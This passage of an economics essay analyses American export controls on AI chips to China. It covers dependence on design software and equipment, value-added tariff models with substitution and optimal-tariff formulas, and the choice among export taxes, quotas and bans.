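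Dallas concludes from this that piracy is unworkable, because a designer with a stolen copy would have to steal it again and redo the design after every update. That seems right for a chip made by TSMC but less convincing for one made in China, since a Chinese foundry writes its own kits and has little reason to refuse a domestic customer whose licence has lapsed.

It is hard to estimate how many years China would need to fully replace American chip design software, because the work depends on foundries as well as programmers. Every new tool has to be checked against real chips, and a mistake can ruin an expensive design. Replacement should come sooner for older manufacturing processes, whose design kits change little.

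Designers also license ready-made circuits, such as processor cores and the circuits that connect a chip to its memory. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, sell many of these, but the best-known licensor, Arm, is British with a Japanese owner. Nvidia uses Arm's instruction set, the list of commands a processor can carry out, in the Grace processor that accompanies some of its AI chips. National market shares would not be very informative for a company like Arm, whose engineers work in several countries.

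The main alternative to Arm is RISC-V, an instruction set (the list of commands a chip can carry out) that anyone may use without a licence fee. The foundation that manages it moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland as a precaution against American sanctions, and according to Dallas, nearly half of its premier members are Chinese. RISC-V is available now, but it replaces only the instruction set. Chipmakers still have to design the circuits that carry out the commands, usually with American software.

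EDA software, licensed circuits and related services bring in far less money than chipmaking equipment. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association, reports that their worldwide revenue was $5.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, a year's sales would be about a sixth of the $135.1 billion that SEMI (2026) estimates the world spent on chipmaking equipment in 2025.

### Chipmaking equipment and its parts

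American firms accounted for 41% of the value added in chipmaking equipment in 2024, and Europe and Japan for 24% each, according to industry figures that American Action Forum cites. The American share varies widely by type of machine. Dallas, again using a 2021 source, puts it at about 90% for several kinds of deposition machine, which lay thin films on the wafer, and at 60% to 75% for others. No American firm competes with ASML in the most advanced lithography machines, which project the pattern onto the wafer.

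Tokyo Electron and other Japanese and European companies compete with American toolmakers in many of the other steps. Chinese toolmakers do too, mostly on less advanced processes. But a foundry needs equipment for every step, so if it can replace nine American machines but not the tenth, it still can't make the chip without American equipment.

Chipmaking machines built outside the United States also depend on American parts. ASML makes the light source for its most advanced lithography machines at its subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego, while the German company Zeiss supplies the optics. American firms also sell pumps, valves and power supplies to toolmakers around the world. Many of these parts cost little compared with the machine, but replacing one can take months of testing, because a small change in pressure or power can spoil wafers.

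Cutting off equipment works slowly because the supplier can't take back machines it has already installed. It can stop sending engineers, spare parts and software updates, and the machines' performance then declines over time. Meanwhile, the owner can push old machines further than their makers intended. SMIC, China's leading foundry, made 7-nanometre chips with equipment suited to much less advanced 28-nanometre ones, though at higher cost and with more defects. Dallas thinks SMIC could reach 5 nanometres this way but no further.

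### What the United States does not supply

Several of the hardest inputs to replace come from outside the United States. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processor chips, and its packaging process, CoWoS, is used to make virtually every high-end AI chip, as Epoch AI reports. A competitor would also have to replace Korean memory and Dutch lithography machines.

These foreign inputs, not American ones, limited how many AI chips the industry could make in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies advanced dies, packaging and HBM as the main bottlenecks. Packaging was the tightest around the start of 2025, when four American designers used 98% to 99% of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then needed a year to go from about 39,000 packaging wafers a month to 66,000, and a newcomer would need longer because it would lack the know-how, suppliers and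 customers that TSMC already had.

By the second half of 2025, memory was the scarcer input. Over the whole year, the same four designers bought about 90% of the world's HBM, partly because the American controls of December 2024 had cut Chinese purchases. Complying with those controls probably cost the Korean manufacturers less because of the shortage, since they could sell Nvidia the memory they could no longer sell to China, but it would cost them more in a glut.

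### Why a small input can stop production

Economists often describe a producer's choice of inputs with a constant-elasticity cost function. Suppose a foundry combines one American input, at price p, with everything else, at price q. The lowest cost of making one unit is:

c = [w × p^(1−σ) + (1−w) × q^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

The weight w equals the American input's share of the cost when both prices start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the foundry can switch away from that input. If σ is 5, a 1% rise in the input's relative price makes the foundry use about 5% less of it relative to everything else. The formula does not work at σ = 1, where the cost is p^w × q^(1−w) instead.

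A complete cutoff has the same effect as an infinite price. If σ is greater than 1, the American term in the formula shrinks to zero as p rises. With q still at 1, the unit cost becomes:

c = (1−w)^(−1/(σ−1))

Losing an input with a weight of 2% and an elasticity of 5 multiplies the cost by 0.98^(−0.25), or about 1.005, an increase of 0.5%. If the elasticity σ is 1 or less, the cost grows without limit as the input's price p rises. No amount of the other inputs can then make up for the missing one, and production stops.

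| Elasticity of substitution | Effect of losing an input with a 2% weight |
|---|---|
| 5 | Unit cost rises by 0.5% |
| 2 | Unit cost rises by 2% |
| 1.5 | Unit cost rises by 4% |
| 1.1 | Unit cost rises by 22% |
| 1 or less | Production stops |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real input. By the same formula, losing an input with a weight of 80% and an elasticity of 5 would raise a producer's costs by about 50%, a serious increase but one it could survive. That producer would be better off than one that lost an input with a weight of 2% and an elasticity of 1.

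The elasticity also depends on how much time the producer has. A foundry can't swap an American deposition machine for a Japanese one within a week, so σ may be close to zero at first. Over several years it can test other machines and adjust its process, and σ rises. The formula leaves out this delay. It also assumes that everything else stays available at the old price, which would be wrong if every foundry turned to the same Japanese supplier. Economists usually estimate elasticities from modest price changes, which are weak evidence about the effects of a total cutoff.

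### Dallas's objection to chokepoints

American officials and analysts often use the term "chokepoint" for an input that few firms outside the United States can supply, and judge its strength by American market share. Dallas argues that a high share gives power only if production runs in a straight line through the input and the target country needs the product at the end of that line. Otherwise, he says, the chokepoint may be a "mirage".

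Dallas's main evidence is the contrast between two Chinese companies. Huawei depended on American EDA software and SMIC on American machines, and American firms held very high shares of both markets. Yet Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, while SMIC's more than doubled between the third quarters of 2019 and 2022. Dallas attributes much of the difference to software licences being easier to withdraw than installed machines.

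The contrast between Huawei and SMIC is real, but Dallas concludes too much from it. Huawei also lost TSMC as a supplier and Google's apps for its phones, so the software cutoff explains only part of its fall. SMIC received state support, gained Chinese customers who had no other supplier, and sold chips during a worldwide shortage, when foundries everywhere did well.

Dallas's example of a true chokepoint is Android, Google's operating system for phones. Around 2021 it ran on 78% of mobile devices in China, although Beijing had blocked nearly all of Google's other products years earlier. Huawei released HarmonyOS as a replacement in 2021, but engineers who examined it found that it was Android with a few changes. Android was hard to leave because users wanted its apps and developers wanted its users. But in October 2024, about five years after Huawei's listing, the company released a version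 of HarmonyOS that does not run Android apps. Android was then no longer a chokepoint for Huawei inside China, though Huawei's phones abroad still suffer from the lack of Google's apps. CUDA is hard to replace for a similar reason, and five years may be a rough guide to how long a determined company needs to overcome this kind of chokepoint.

Dallas expects Chinese firms to work around chokepoints as well as try to copy the restricted technology. They can redesign products to use older chips, as Huawei reportedly could by moving its 5G base stations from 14-nanometre to 28-nanometre chips. This works less well for developers of large AI models, who can use almost any amount of extra computing power, than for base stations, which only have to handle a certain amount of traffic.

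Chinese firms could also train their models in data centres abroad. Dallas wrote that they could buy as many advanced chips for this as they liked, but the October 2023 rule had already extended the chip controls to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. This route exploits a gap in the rules without replacing the American input, because a model trained on Nvidia chips in Malaysia still depends on Nvidia chips.

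Linking many weaker Chinese chips together is a more serious alternative because it doesn't need Nvidia's design. For the same computing power, it costs more and uses more electricity. It also takes more dies, memory and packaging, which Chinese factories need foreign machines to produce in large numbers. The dependence therefore shifts from American design to foreign equipment, which is harder to replace.

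Dallas's objection is strongest when controls aim to limit China's military strength in general. Chinese engineers who can't get the best chips may turn to robots, drone swarms and other products that run on older chips. A control could keep every advanced AI chip out of China without affecting these weapons.

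## What value-added models say about tariffs

A country that earns four fifths of the price of a foreign-made chip loses money when that price falls. Tariffs tend to push foreign producers' prices down, so the country's government has a reason to hold back on them. Blanchard, Bown and Johnson (2024), in *Global Value Chains and Trade Policy*, turn this idea into a formula and compare it with real tariffs. Their model covers tariffs rather than export controls, but it also deals with domestic inputs inside foreign-made products.

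### Why a government might tax imports

Suppose a country, Home, buys a product from another, Foreign, for $100 a unit, and Home's government introduces a 10% tariff. Home is a large customer, so when its buyers cut back, Foreign's producers lower their price to $96. The tariff adds $9.60, and Home's buyers pay $105.60. Of the $9.60 the government collects on each unit, Home's buyers bear $5.60 and Foreign's producers bear $4.

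A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. A tariff that makes foreigners sell at a lower price improves Home's terms of trade, and the desire for this gain is called the terms-of-trade motive. The tariff also causes a loss, because people in Home go without some imports that they value at more than the foreign price. For a large country, the gain from a small tariff exceeds this loss, but a very high tariff stops the trade, so Home's best rate lies in between.

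Home's optimal tariff depends on the export supply elasticity, which measures how strongly foreign producers cut their sales to Home when the price falls. If the elasticity is 5, a 1% fall in the price reduces those sales by 5%. The optimal tariff is 1 divided by the elasticity, or 20% in this case. A country too small to affect foreign prices faces an infinite elasticity, so its optimal tariff is zero. The rule assumes that other governments do not retaliate, and "optimal" means best for Home, not for the world.

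### How embedded inputs weaken the motive

Now suppose companies in Home supply inputs for Foreign's product and earn $25 of its $100 price. When the price falls by 4%, Foreign's producers have less money to pay their suppliers. If the suppliers' income also falls by 4%, they lose $1 per unit, and Home gains $3 from abroad instead of $4. If the suppliers earned $80 of the price, they would lose $3.20 and Home would gain only 80 cents. A government that counts its suppliers' income will therefore choose a lower tariff.

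The suppliers share the loss because they make their inputs for one product in one country and cannot sell them elsewhere. In the basic model, Foreign's producers first pay wages and then split the rest among their suppliers in fixed proportions, so a lower price leaves less for each supplier.

The case for a tariff is also weaker when foreign suppliers earn part of the price of Home's own products. The tariff lets Home's factories raise their price by $5.60, to $105.60. Normally that increase moves from Home's buyers to Home's producers and stays in the country. But if foreign suppliers earn a fifth of the price, about $1.12 of the increase goes abroad. This happens even if Home cannot influence foreign prices, so it applies to small countries as well. The effect can be substantial, because foreign value added makes up 20% of the value of finished manufactured goods in many countries and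 more than half in some industries.

### The formula

With simpler letters for some of the symbols, Blanchard and colleagues' formula for the optimal tariff is:

τ = 1 + (1/ε) × [1 − a × DVA/(pF × E) − b × FVA/(pH × E) × 1/|λ|]

- τ is one plus the tariff rate, so 1.15 means a tariff of 15%.
- ε is the export supply elasticity.
- DVA is the income that Home's suppliers earn from all of Foreign's output of the product.
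- a is the pass-through to those suppliers, meaning the percentage change in the return on their inputs when the price in Foreign changes by 1%.
- FVA is the income that foreign suppliers earn from Home's output of the product.
- b is the pass-through to the foreign suppliers when the price in Home changes by 1%.
- pF and pH are the prices in Foreign and in Home.
- E is the quantity that Foreign exports to Home.
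- λ is the change in the price in Foreign divided by the change in the price in Home when the tariff rises. It is negative because the two prices move in opposite directions, and |λ| is its size without the minus sign.

If neither country uses the other's inputs, DVA and FVA are zero and the old rule of 1 divided by the elasticity returns.

With an elasticity of 5, a pass-through of 1 and no foreign content in Home's goods, the optimal tariff is 1/5, or 20%, if Home's suppliers earn nothing from Foreign's product. If their income from it equals a quarter of the value of Home's imports, the optimal tariff is 20% × (1 − 0.25), or 15%. If their income equals four fifths of that value, roughly the American share of the price of an Nvidia B200, the optimal tariff is 4%.

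The pass-through matters as much as the content. In the basic model it is at least 1, because wages do not fall with the price of the product. If half of the $100 price goes to wages, a $4 price cut comes entirely out of the suppliers' $50. Their income falls by about 8%, twice the 4% fall in price, so the pass-through is 2. Blanchard and colleagues get the same value in an example in their appendix.

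| Home suppliers' income as a share of Home's imports | Optimal tariff, pass-through 1 | Optimal tariff, pass-through 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 15% | 10% |
| 80% | 4% | −12% |

A negative tariff is a subsidy on imports. The home country would pay to keep up the price of a foreign product because its own suppliers earned so much from it.

The share in the table equals the home content of a single unit only if Foreign sells all its output to Home. Otherwise the share is higher, because the tariff lowers the price of everything Foreign makes, including what it sells at home or to third countries. Suppose Foreign makes 100 units, sells 40 of them to Home for $4,000, and pays Home's suppliers $25 for every unit it makes. The suppliers earn $2,500, or 62.5% of the value of Home's imports, and the optimal tariff with a pass-through of 1 falls to 7.5%. If Foreign paid them $80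 a unit, they would earn twice the value of the imports.

The formula also does not specify what else changes when home content rises. More shared production could alter the elasticity, the volume of trade or the pass-through. In their appendix, Blanchard and colleagues prove that the optimal tariff falls as long as the direct loss to suppliers outweighs any indirect effects.

Suppliers can often find other customers, so Blanchard and colleagues work out a version in which inputs move between countries. A tariff then expands production in Home, which raises demand for inputs there, while demand in Foreign falls. If the inputs are easy to redirect, Home's suppliers could earn more after the tariff. The original result holds if suppliers' income depends more on the price in the country that uses their inputs than on prices elsewhere. That seems likely for a part made to one customer's design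 and less likely for a commodity such as copper.

### When a government favours particular suppliers

So far a dollar counts the same whoever earns it. In the political version of the model, the government adds extra weight to the income of certain groups. It maximises:

G = V + sum over all products of (δP × π + δD × DVA + δF × FVA)

Here V is the welfare of the country's people, and π is what home production of a product yields after wages. The three δ terms are the extra weights on home production, on home suppliers to foreign producers, and on foreign suppliers to home producers. Home suppliers' income is already part of V, so if δD is 1, each dollar they earn counts twice.

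The optimal tariff on a product from one particular country becomes:

τ = 1 + (1/ε) × [1 + (δP/|λ|) × Q/E − (1 + δD) × a × DVA/(pF × E) − ((1 − δF)/|λ|) × b × FVA/(pH × E) − Ω]

Q is the quantity Home produces, and Ω represents the effects of trade shifting to third countries, which can be positive or negative. DVA now covers only the income Home's suppliers earn in the country that faces the tariff. FVA still covers suppliers from every foreign country, since they all gain when the price in Home rises.

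In the earlier case with a quarter home content, a δD of 1 cuts the tariff from 15% to 10%, and a δD of 3 cuts it to zero. A government that favours its own producers of the finished product sets a higher tariff. This effect is strongest when imports are small relative to home production, because a tariff then helps many producers and disrupts little trade. Giving weight to foreign suppliers can also raise the tariff, since the government then minds less when they collect part of the gain.

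### Tariffs in 14 economies, 1995–2015

Blanchard and colleagues looked for these patterns in the tariffs of 13 countries and the European Union, which they treated as one country. The group includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They used tariffs on finished goods at five-year intervals from 1995 to 2015, averaged within 14 broad industries.

They took the income shares from the World Input-Output Database, which records what each industry in each country buys from every other. Suppose a Chinese company puts $300 of Taiwanese components into a computer, and the Taiwanese maker spends a tenth of its revenue on American parts. The computer then contains $30 of American parts, although the Chinese company bought nothing from the United States. The calculation follows such purchases back through every stage:

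Y = (I − A)⁻¹ × f

In this equation, f lists each industry's finished goods, A lists the inputs each industry needs per dollar of output, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. Y is the total output needed at all stages of production. Multiplying each industry's part of Y by its value added per dollar of output gives the income each country earns.

World Trade Organization rules complicated the test because a member must normally charge all other members the same rate, the most-favoured-nation (MFN) tariff. It may charge some partners less, for example under a trade agreement, but it may not charge any of them more. Blanchard and colleagues therefore measured how far each tariff lay below the MFN rate. They compared an importer's different partners within the same industry and year, and controlled for anything that lowered the tariffs an exporter's industry faced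 everywhere and for imports relative to home production.

Tariffs were about 5 percentage points lower on partners whose goods contained the most income for the importer than on those whose goods contained the least. That is large relative to the median tariff of around 8%, but it compares extremes, since the highest ratio of home income to imports was typically about 150 times the lowest. Doubling the ratio was associated with a tariff only about 0.7 points lower. The association was more than twice as strong once Blanchard and colleagues corrected for the MFN ceiling, which hides cases where a government would have liked to charge more.

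Trade agreements account for much of the association. Controlling for them shrinks the gap from 5 points to a little over 2. Among pairs of countries without an agreement, the gap is less than 1 point, or about 3 points after the correction for the ceiling. Between countries with an agreement, Blanchard and colleagues found no clear effect of home content. They had expected a weaker effect there, because negotiators can bargain away each side's attempts to push down the other's prices. They also warn that home content helps predict which countries sign agreements, so controlling for agreements discards useful evidence. But countries sign trade agreements for many reasons, and the 5-point figure probably reflects some of those reasons.

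Causation may also run the other way, because companies build supply chains where tariffs are already low. Some evidence suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Tariffs were lower where the home content came from manufacturing, which tends to supply specialised inputs, but not where it came from other industries. The theory predicts this difference, because makers of specialised inputs lose the most when their customer's price falls.

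Blanchard and colleagues also studied temporary trade barriers, which governments can aim at a single country, such as extra duties on goods they think foreigners are selling too cheaply. China was the exporter in about 30% of the cases with such a barrier, roughly three times as many as the next country. Importers used fewer barriers against Chinese industries whose products contained more of the importer's own value added, and this association was over four times as strong for China as for other exporters. The study measured that value added five years before the barriers, since many had been in force for years. Importers seem to have chosen their targets in China partly to spare their own suppliers.

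### Simulating a break with China

Blanchard and colleagues fitted a larger version of the model to 2005 trade and tariff data to estimate how much shared production affects tariffs overall. This version treats all finished goods as one sector and keeps the MFN ceiling. When they removed all international trade in inputs, the average tariff rose from 5% to 9.25%. The average discount below the MFN rate shrank from 4.9 percentage points to 0.7, because governments in the model then had little reason to favour one trading partner over another.

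Blanchard and colleagues also simulated a narrower break, in which a group they call the G7 (Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United States) stopped supplying inputs to Chinese producers. These economies then earned less from inputs in Chinese goods, so they had less to lose from low Chinese prices, and their optimal tariffs on Chinese goods rose. Other countries' optimal tariffs hardly changed. They conclude that restricting inputs to China and taxing Chinese goods are complementary, meaning that the first makes the second more attractive.

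How much each economy's optimal tariff rose depended on its trade with China. Losing the inputs made Chinese production more expensive, so the group also imported less from China. American suppliers' income from Chinese goods fell by roughly as much as American imports from China. Japanese suppliers' income fell by more than Japan's imports did, so Japan's optimal tariff rose more.

The direction of this result follows fairly directly from the formula, but its size depends on a strong assumption. To reproduce the tariffs that governments actually charged, Blanchard and colleagues had to set the extra weight on home suppliers, δD, at 9, so that a dollar of their income counts ten times. With an elasticity of 5, a pass-through of 1 and no other political weights, the optimal tariff would fall to zero once home suppliers earned a tenth of the value of the imports. Suppliers may be that influential,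 or the weight may capture diplomacy and trade agreements, which lower tariffs between closely linked countries for other reasons.

The simulation takes a complete cutoff as given. It sets the elasticity of substitution between inputs from different countries at 4, which rules out irreplaceable inputs.

### What the model leaves out

All these results are for tariffs on finished goods and do not extend to tariffs on inputs, such as a chip that a server maker buys. In the basic model, foreign suppliers cannot sell their inputs elsewhere, so the optimal input tariff takes all of their income. Blanchard and colleagues reject this result as unrealistic because actual input tariffs are low. If suppliers can respond, the optimal tariff depends on details such as whether home and foreign inputs are substitutes or complements, and there is no general rule. The data also group chips into a broad industry,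 electrical and optical equipment, where the official figures may record a chip designer's income in the wrong place.

The model also excludes export taxes because governments seldom use them and the US Constitution forbids them. A government in the model can therefore affect foreign producers only through what its country buys from them, and has no equivalent of an export control. The government's aims are income, welfare and the interests of favoured groups, and national security is not a separate aim.

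### The effective rate of protection

An older value-added measure addresses a different question, namely how much a given set of tariffs helps an industry that pays tariffs on its own inputs. American tariffs on cars help American carmakers, for example, but tariffs on steel raise their costs. The economist Max Corden popularised a formula for the net effect, the effective rate of protection, in 1966:

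Effective rate = (tariff on the product − input share × tariff on inputs) ÷ (1 − input share)

Suppose inputs make up 60% of a car's cost. A 10% tariff on cars alone gives carmakers an effective rate of protection of 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or 25%, because they add only 40% of the car's value but keep the whole price increase. Adding a 10% tariff on inputs reduces the rate to 10%. If the tariff on inputs is 25% instead, the rate is −12.5%, and carmakers would be better off with no tariffs.

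Trade theorists complained that it was unclear what this formula measured. The formula also takes world prices as given and ignores inputs that cross several borders. *Effective Protection with Global Value Chains* (Blanchard, Boice and Johnson, 2025) redefines the rate as the subsidy to buyers of an industry's value added that would raise demand for that value added as much as the tariffs do. This version follows inputs across countries and includes every country's tariffs. By this measure, the American tariffs of 2025 raised protection more on average for industries that supply inputs, such as metals, than for industries that use them, such as machinery and shipbuilding. The paper also finds that a country's tariff on a close production partner can reduce demand for the country's own value added, because the partner's goods contain some of it.

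## What carries over from tariffs to export controls

In the tariff model, the income that American suppliers earn from a foreign-made chip is a reason for restraint. The same applies to export controls, because suppliers can lose the whole sale. But the chip's American inputs also bring it under American law.

The more American suppliers earn from a foreign-made product, the more reason the government has for restraint in controlling it, but its legal power to control the product doesn't depend on those earnings. Under the foreign direct product rule, one essential American inspection machine can bring a chip under the law as surely as an entire American design. A government is therefore freest to control products with only a little domestic content, because the controls will hardly affect its own suppliers.

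A control also costs suppliers more per unit than a tariff does. In the earlier example, a 10% tariff cost home suppliers $1 of the $25 they earned from each unit. If a control stops the sale, they lose all $25, and the government collects no tariff revenue to offset the loss, so the security benefit has to justify the whole cost.

### A condition for denying one chip

The following condition is a simple illustration and does not come from any published model. A government should deny a chip to the target country if:

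(1 − r) × D > (1 + w) × s × P

- r is the share of the chip's computing power that the target country replaces from other sources.
- D is the security value, in dollars, of denying the target country one chip that it cannot replace.
- w is the extra political weight on home suppliers' income, like δD in the tariff formula.
- s is the home country's share of the income from the chip.
- P is the chip's price.

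The left side is the security benefit that remains after replacement, and the right side is the home country's loss of income. Suppose the target country replaces 30% of the computing power it loses. An American-designed chip sells for $30,000, and American suppliers earn 80% of that, or $24,000. A chip designed by a Chinese company and made in Taiwan sells for $10,000, and American suppliers of software and machines earn 5% of that, or $500.

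| Chip | Political weight w | Denial pays if D exceeds | As a share of the price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| American-designed | 0 | $34,300 | 114% |
| American-designed | 0.5 | $51,400 | 171% |
| Foreign-designed | 0 | $710 | 7% |

The condition simplifies a great deal, and it depends on D, which nobody can observe. It counts all of the suppliers' income as lost, although some of their engineers and capital would find other work. It values each chip separately, although a thousand chips in one data centre may be worth far more together. It assumes that no denied chip reaches the target country by another route and that the target country doesn't retaliate. It also leaves out foreign losses. When Washington blocks the foreign-designed chip, companies outside the United States, some of them in friendly countries, lose most of the other $9,500.

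Even so, the condition predicts that Washington will block Chinese-designed chips from Taiwanese foundries sooner, and with fewer exceptions, than it blocks Nvidia's chips. The history so far fits: in 2020 Washington stopped TSMC from making chips designed by Huawei, more than two years before it restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to all of China. In 2026 it began to license sales of Nvidia's H200 there. But this is weak evidence, because Washington had other reasons to single out Huawei.

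We also can't tell from a change of policy which part of the condition changed. Suppose D is $40,000, so the government initially does better by denying the sale of the American-designed chip. It should allow the sale if better Chinese chips raise replacement from 30% to 50%, which lifts the threshold to $48,000. It would also allow the sale if lobbying raised its political weight on suppliers from zero to 0.2, which lifts the threshold to about $41,100.

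### When the foundry is full

A supplier loses little if it can sell the denied chip to someone else. Let q be the share of the lost income that suppliers recover this way. The right side of the condition becomes (1 + w) × (1 − q) × s × P. If q is 0.9, the threshold for the American-designed chip falls from $34,300 to about $3,400.

During the packaging and memory shortages of 2024 and 2025, Nvidia could probably sell elsewhere most of what it could not ship to China. A shortage makes it even easier to justify blocking a Chinese-designed chip. If the freed capacity goes to an American designer and is enough to make even a tenth of a $30,000 chip, American suppliers gain $2,400 and lose $500, so the control raises American income even without the security benefit.

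In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, law professors Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) argue that lost Chinese sales matter even while capacity is short, because companies plan research and factories years ahead and invest more in invention when they expect a larger market. They are responding to the argument that Chinese demand only raises prices during a shortage, so losing it does no harm. They accept that output may not suffer in the short run.

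Their reply is convincing about the direction of the effect, but the evidence they cite concerns market size in general. It doesn't show how much research a chip designer would cut if it lost China while still having eager customers elsewhere. The cost of a control during a shortage also understates its long-run cost, because as new factories open, suppliers recover less of their lost income and the target country has time to find substitutes. If q falls to 0.3 and r rises to 0.6, denying the American-designed chip is worthwhile only if D exceeds $42,000, about twelve times the threshold during the shortage.

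### Which tariff results survive

Some results from the economics of tariffs apply to export controls almost unchanged, while others would mislead anyone who borrowed them.

| Result or assumption for tariffs | For export controls |
|---|---|
| Home suppliers bear part of the cost of a barrier against foreign goods | Holds, and the loss per unit is larger |
| Governments that favour these suppliers choose lower barriers | Holds |
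| A price gap between two markets encourages evasion | Holds, but a ban puts no ceiling on the gap |
| A moderate tax is usually better than a ban | Depends on who the buyers are and how the harm grows |
| Home's share of the income shows how much a barrier matters | Fails as a measure of power over the target |
| Suppliers and foreign producers cannot replace each other | Fails, because replacement decides whether a control works |
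| The government cares only about income and favoured groups | Fails, because such a government would have no reason to deny the chip |

Supplier pressure carries over, but probably more weakly. To reproduce actual tariffs, Blanchard and colleagues had to give home suppliers' income an extra weight of 9. With that weight in the condition above, denying the American-designed chip would be worthwhile only if D exceeded about $343,000, more than eleven times the chip's price. Washington may have valued denial that highly in 2022, but it seems more likely that suppliers have less influence over security policy than that weight implies for tariffs, especially as the weight may reflect more than lobbying.

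Bloomfield and Gordon describe export controls as a tax on the companies that keep the United States ahead, and propose tax credits to make up for the lost sales. In the condition, a credit could reduce the pressure behind w, so the threshold might fall from $51,400 back towards $34,300. The $24,000 loss would remain, because taxpayers would bear whatever the credit spared the suppliers. The credits would therefore have to justify their cost through steadier policy or more research.

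### Taxes, quotas and bans

The economist Abba Lerner showed in 1936 that, when a country's trade is balanced, a uniform tax on all its imports has the same effect as a uniform tax on all its exports. His result applies to uniform taxes, so it doesn't justify using the formula for import tariffs to set the best export tax on a single product. A large exporting country can gain by taxing exports, because foreigners then pay a higher price. But a company with as much power over its price as Nvidia can already charge foreigners the most profitable price, so the government has less to gain from a tax.

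*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) treats an export ban as an infinitely high export tax. In its model, a finite tax can also represent a ban that only some sellers obey, since the buyer then has to pay more to find the others. A quota, which allows a fixed number of sales, raises the price much as a tax does. The government collects the extra money under a tax, whoever holds the right to buy or sell collects it under a quota, and smugglers collect it when buyers evade a ban.

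Suppose D is $50,000 for the American-designed chip and replacement is still 30%. The net harm from a sale is then $35,000. American suppliers earn only $24,000, so a ban is better than an untaxed sale. But with a tax of more than $11,000, the American income from each sale would exceed the net harm. A Chinese company that valued the chip at $45,000 would still buy it, while one that valued it at $38,000 would not. On these numbers a tax is better than a ban, because it stops only the sales that aren't worth the risk.

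The result depends on the harm being the same for every buyer. The companies willing to pay the most may be those training the most advanced models, or suppliers to the army. If so, a tax would deter harmless customers while the dangerous ones kept buying. Officials reviewing each licence can consider who the buyer is, at least if the buyer tells the truth, whereas a uniform tax affects buyers with the same budget equally.

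Martin Weitzman's 1974 comparison of taxes and quantity limits explained that uncertainty can also favour a fixed limit. A tax fixes the extra cost per chip but lets buyers decide how many to buy, so a government that underestimates demand will let too many through. This does serious damage if the harm rises steeply beyond a certain amount of computing power, such as the amount needed to train a particularly dangerous model. If the harm rises steadily, an error in the number of chips matters less and a tax is safer.

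Taxes and bans also give different incentives to cheat. If a company can buy a chip legally for $30,000 plus a $7,500 tax, a smuggler can save it at most $7,500. Under a ban, a company that values the chip at $45,000 would pay a smuggler up to $15,000 above the normal price, and a company that values it more would pay more. A tax high enough to deter most buyers would create much the same incentive to smuggle as a ban.

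The Constitution bans taxes on exports, which limits the trade tools Washington can use, although the 25% tariff on H200s bound for China comes close to such a tax.

### A formal model of dual-use goods

*Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, by the Harvard economists Alekseev and Lin (2025), adds the missing security motive to a model of trade in dual-use goods, which have both military and civilian uses. The government in the model values both its people's consumption and its chance of winning a military contest with a rival. It can tax exports that would strengthen the rival's army.

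The best tax depends on where the goods end up. Military centrality is the share of an export's sales that reaches the foreign military, including sales through other industries. Distortion centrality is the share that returns to the home country inside imported goods, which the tax makes more expensive. In their example, about 20 cents of each dollar of American chip exports to China goes to the Chinese military and about 10 cents comes back in electronics. In outline, the security part of the export tax is:

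tax = (m × military centrality − distortion centrality) ÷ ε

Here m is the importance of the military contest relative to consumption, and ε is the elasticity of import demand, which measures how easily the foreign country can do without the good. The values of m and ε in this example are invented. If both are 2, the tax is (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ 2, or 15%. If ε is instead 6, because China can easily switch to its own chips, the tax is 5%. A government that can only choose between a ban and free trade should choose the ban if the best tax would be high enough. Alekseev and Lin suggest that actual chip bans may be second-best policies of this kind.

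They also tested whether governments consider how easily a good can be replaced. They used American defence purchases to calculate a score of each good's military use, adjusted for how easily buyers can find a substitute. This score accounted for 85% of the variation in which goods the security authorities list as dual-use. Without the adjustment, it accounted for 59%, and the share of a good's sales that go to the military accounted for only 35%. Officials who draw up these lists seem to consider how hard a good is to replace as well as whether armies use it.

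The value of security is the hardest quantity to estimate. Alekseev and Lin infer it from military budgets, assuming that a government spends on its military until the last tax dollar is worth as much there as it would be to a household. For a possible conflict between the United States and China, they estimate that the US government values winning at 2.5 times annual US GDP. They warn that this figure is sensitive to assumptions about existing stocks of weapons.

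With American GDP at roughly $30 trillion, that prize would be worth about $75 trillion. Denying China a million American-designed chips, at a loss of $24,000 each, would cost $24 billion, which would be worthwhile if it raised the American chance of winning by 0.03 percentage points. By this reasoning almost any control looks worthwhile, and nobody can measure so small a change in the odds. The estimate therefore helps explain why governments accept large costs for security, but it can't show that a particular control is worth them.

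The model also leaves out much of the case for controlling AI chips. In the model, denying a good has value only if the good would reach the foreign military, but American officials also worry about AI models that civilian laboratories train. Chips used in those laboratories would add little to military centrality.

In Alekseev and Lin's simulation of a conflict, sending goods through third countries halved the effect of trade policy. China's export policy had more effect than American export policy when the United States acted alone, but far less when the whole Western coalition joined in. Industrial policy was five times as effective as trade policy, because most defence production is domestic.

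### Why income share is a poor measure of power

The American share of a chip's price determines what Washington gives up by blocking the chip. It says little about how much the target suffers. Clayton and colleagues calculate a country's loss when a powerful rival cuts it off from some of its inputs:

loss = β × 1/(σ − 1) × log(1/(1 − Ω))

Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes on the inputs it loses, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, which must be greater than 1 here. β, between 0 and 1, measures how much output grows when a producer uses more of every input. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for a foundry that loses an input, with the cost increase in logarithms. A small input that is hard to replace can therefore matter more than a large one that is easy to replace.

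The home country's share of the income from the inputs does not appear in the formula. A large economy also tends to lose less, because it spends much of its money on its own products. China's economic loss from missing AI chips could therefore be small even if the effect on its most advanced AI were large.

*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) estimates how losses would fall across the world economy if two countries stopped trading with each other. It defines a country's power over a trading partner as its capacity to harm that partner more than itself by ending their trade. Using data on 80 economies and 50 industries, the paper simulates a break between each of the 3,160 pairs of countries. In the median pair, one side lost more than four times as much as the other, relative to its size. The United States had power over all 79 partners, including China,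 and China had power over all of its partners except the United States.

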